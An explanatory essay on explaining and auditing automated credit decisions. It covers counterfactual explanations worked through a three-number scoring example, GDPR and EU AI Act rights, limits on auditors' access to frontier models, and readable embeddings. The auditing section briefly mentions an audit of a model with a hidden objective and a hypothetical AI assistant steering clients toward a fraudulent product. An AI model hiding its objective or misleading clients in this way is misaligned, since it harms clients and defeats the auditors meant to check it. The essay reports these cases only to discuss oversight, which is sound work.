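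Suppose a company turns each customer's record into a vector of three numbers, computes a score from it, and refuses a contract to anyone who scores below 50. A customer with three late payments and one year at her current address gets the vector (−2, 4, 3). Her score is 7 times the first number, minus 3 times the second, plus 20 times the third, which is −14 − 12 + 60 = 34. If the company sent her all of this, she would find nothing in it to dispute.

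The company can instead change her record, run it through the system again, and note which changes reverse the decision. Researchers call the results counterfactual explanations.

| Change to the record | Vector | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 4, 3) | 34 | Refused |
| One late payment instead of three | (0, 2, 3) | 54 | Accepted |
| Five years at her address instead of one | (2, 8, 3) | 50 | Accepted |
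| Two late payments and three years at her address | (1, 5, 3) | 52 | Accepted |
| An address in the next district | (−2, 4, 4) | 54 | Accepted |

The customer can act on the second row. If she has in fact paid late only once, she can produce her bank statements and have the record corrected, even if neither she nor the company knows what the coordinates encode.

But all four explanations are true, and the company chooses which to give. It could tell her about the late payments and leave out her district, even though she might have better grounds to contest the use of her district, for example if most people there belong to an ethnic minority. Under the ruling she should at least learn that the company used her address, though that would tell her less than learning that she would have got the contract if she lived a few streets away.

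None of the explanations includes the mechanism either. A second company might calculate no score and accept anyone who has at most one late payment, or at least five years at the same address, or both at most two late payments and at least three years at the same address. It could truthfully give our customer the first three explanations in the table. But someone in her district with four late payments and five years at the same address scores 40 with the first company, which refuses him, while the second accepts him. Explanations that are correct for one customer therefore don't show what the rule is or whether it is sensible.

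The type of input also matters. A late payment is easy to add or remove. If the company embeds free text, such as the descriptions on a bank statement, deleting one line may shift every coordinate a little, and there are too many possible edits to try them all. The explanation then depends heavily on which edits the company tries.

### A second right, partly postponed

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, and the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The article applies to most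 of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned, though this is less clear than it should be. A few days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

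However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, so a lender could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027 and that the right doesn't apply before then. Until someone settles this, a person in CK's position has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated.

### What auditors get to see

An explanation given to one customer can't show how a system treats everyone else. Finding that out is an auditor's job. Most of the recent work on auditors' access concerns the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, most outside evaluators of those models could only send inputs and read outputs. They usually had the same access as any member of the public. Their assessments covered a system at one point in time, and companies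 often updated the system without letting them evaluate it again. Evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Outside evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

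In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, develop the argument. Querying a model samples only a few of its possible inputs, so an auditor can easily miss a dangerous ability. Access to activations makes the search for failures more effective, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Auditors who also know how the company trained and tested the model can check its claims. The audit of a model with a hidden objective fits this view, since the only team that failed was the one limited to black-box access.

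There is also a good case for auditing outputs. An output test measures what a system does to people without relying on methods for reading activations, whose errors are hard to detect. It is also safer for the company, because even limited access to a model's internals carries risks. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues accept that black-box tests can find dangerous abilities before release while keeping the model secure. They think technical and legal safeguards can make deeper access safe too, for instance an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the model without receiving its weights.

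An output test can reveal more when there are fewer possible inputs. The credit scorer in the example takes three facts about a customer. With 0 to 10 late payments, 0 to 40 years at an address and two districts, there are only 11 × 41 × 2 = 902 possible records. An auditor could submit them all and learn every decision the system can make, including how much the district matters, without seeing any vectors. Nobody can do this with a chatbot, or with a scorer that reads bank statements, so Casper's argument is much stronger for those systems than for a scorer with a few columns of data. But the 902 decisions wouldn't show where the training data came from, or whether the company gave the auditor the system it actually uses.

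An outsider investigating after something has gone wrong is in an even weaker position. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and the documents the assistant looked up. The company that built the model can check whether somebody tampered with the training data. A regulator typically has to infer the cause from inputs and outputs alone, and can be less confident in the result. If the developer has since updated the model, the regulator may be unable to reproduce the behaviour at all. CK's case has the same problem, since more than five years passed between the first Austrian court ruling and the one in Luxembourg. The scores the expert requested from the months around hers would have helped, because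 they came from the rule in force at the time.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor whose income comes from a few large clients has a reason to be lenient with them, as the accounting scandal at Enron showed.

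More external audits are planned in the United States. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Reuters mentions no commitment on what access the auditors will get, and an auditor with only the public's access would add little beyond independence. The pledges concern model safety and would not help someone whom a bank has turned down.

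### Relying on a score that nobody can explain

Some philosophers doubt that people need an explanation before they can justifiably rely on an opaque system. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. Treatments based on plausible theories, meanwhile, have often turned out to be useless. On this view, careful testing is better evidence that a diagnostic system is reliable than a convincing explanation of its reasoning.

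Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a similar position in 2021, based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable in this sense can come from validation, checks that small changes don't upset its results, its record in use and expert judgement. They add that a justified belief in the output doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on it.

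This position depends on good testing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that a user needs to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice in time. Lawyers in New York have a duty to understand the limits of the AI tools they use, but Williams finds that the evidence they would need doesn't exist. Studies have found that commercial legal research tools give wrong or unsupported answers in 17–33% of cases, but they didn't grade how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would catch them. Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reading the output. A lawyer can look up a cited precedent to check that it exists, but has to do the research again to find one the tool missed.

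A credit scoring system can be reliable enough for the company that uses it but unreliable for the people it refuses. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a phone contract and 500 of them would fail to pay. The system refuses 400 of those 500, along with 200 people who would have paid. It has made 300 mistakes in total, so it is 97% accurate, and the company can reasonably rely on it. But a third of its refusals are wrong. Someone in CK's position who hears only the 97% figure would greatly underestimate the chance that the system was wrong about her.

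The operator also couldn't calculate the 97% from its own records. It finds out whether the people it accepted pay their bills, but it never learns whether the 600 it refused would have done so. To measure how often it refuses people by mistake, it would have to give contracts to some of the people its system rejects and see whether they pay. It could afford this at €10 a month, but the same experiment would be expensive for a mortgage lender. London's comparison with medicine is weaker here, because a clinical trial follows the patients who didn't get the drug as well as those who did.

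Cynthia Rudin drew the opposite conclusion in 2019. She argued that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. An explanation from a second, simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the first, because if it always matched, nobody would need the original. Rudin also rejected the common belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She found that the difference in accuracy is often negligible when the data consist of a few meaningful columns.

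The example supports her. The three-number vector and its weights give exactly the same scores as a points table that starts at 60 for the customer's district or 80 for the next one, adds 4 for each year at the current address, and subtracts 10 for each late payment. The embedding only made the rule harder to see. A customer who sees the table can work out all four counterfactual explanations and see that she gets 20 fewer points because of where she lives. The Court's objection to complex formulas would hardly apply to a rule this short.

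A company might reply that competitors could copy the table and that fraudsters could learn what to fake. Both would harm the company, though the risk of fraud depends on how easily people can falsify the data. The company has a better reply when the opaque model is more accurate. If a readable model wrongly refused 260 people and the opaque one refused 200, 60 more people would lose a contract so that everyone could understand the rule. Rudin's argument is strongest when that gap is close to zero. A company can measure the gap by building both models, and it should have to do so if it wants to use the opaque one, since a refused customer can't build either.

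The two positions also address different people's questions. The operator wants to know whether to rely on the score, and can find that out from good tests. CK wanted to know why she had been refused and whether she could do anything about it, and knowing the system's average performance would be little help with that.

### Embeddings with readable dimensions

A points table doesn't help when the input is free text, where embeddings have a real advantage, so several groups are trying to build embeddings whose dimensions people can read. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) make each dimension the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the questions are "Is the text about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it report on research?", a sentence about a study on the benefits of exercise becomes (1, 0, 1).

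To find useful questions, the researchers sorted about 6.8 million texts into groups and had a language model write questions whose answer was "yes" for one group but not for others. Repeating this within each group gave four levels of questions, from broad to detailed. To see why two texts count as similar, a person reads the questions answered "yes" for both. There may be a great many of these, so the method can replace detailed questions with the broader ones they fall under.

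For each task, the table shows the four levels' scores and the best score of any ordinary embedding model in the comparison. All scores are out of 100.

| Embedding | Questions | Judging similarity | Sorting into topics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary embedding | none | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| Level 4 (most detailed) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
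| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 1 (broadest) | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |

The readable yes-or-no embedding scores about seven points lower than ordinary embeddings at judging similarity, which some users would accept, but it loses nearly half the score in search. BM25, an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored 43.2 and is also easy to understand, so it is a better choice for search. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary embeddings is probably larger today than in the table, because the figures for ordinary embeddings come from a paper published in 2025. The level with 213 questions, the only one that a person could read in full, scored lowest on every task.

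The answers are also less transparent than they look. A small network, trained on a language model's answers for 100 sample texts, predicts each answer from an ordinary, unreadable embedding of the text. Someone who can read the question therefore still can't see how the system arrived at a particular "yes". Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with the system's answers if it answers "yes" too readily.

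Another approach starts from a language model's activations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, the tool from the hidden-objective audits that breaks activations into recurring components. Theirs had 65,536 components, most with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". For each document, they recorded each component's highest value on any token, which gave them one vector with labelled dimensions.

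Here readability did not always reduce accuracy. For finding texts with a particular property, such as a certain tone, these vectors did as well as ordinary embeddings or better, because the researchers could keep only the relevant dimensions. But a language model wrote each component's label from ten phrases that activated the component and ten that didn't, so the label is a guess based on a small sample, and a lender who relied on it would need to test it.

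Neither group tested its vectors on credit decisions. If a lender used the yes-or-no kind on bank statements, it could tell a customer that her score fell because the answer to "Does the record mention a missed payment?" was "yes". She still wouldn't know how the network reached that answer, but she could check it against her statements and show the lender if it was wrong.
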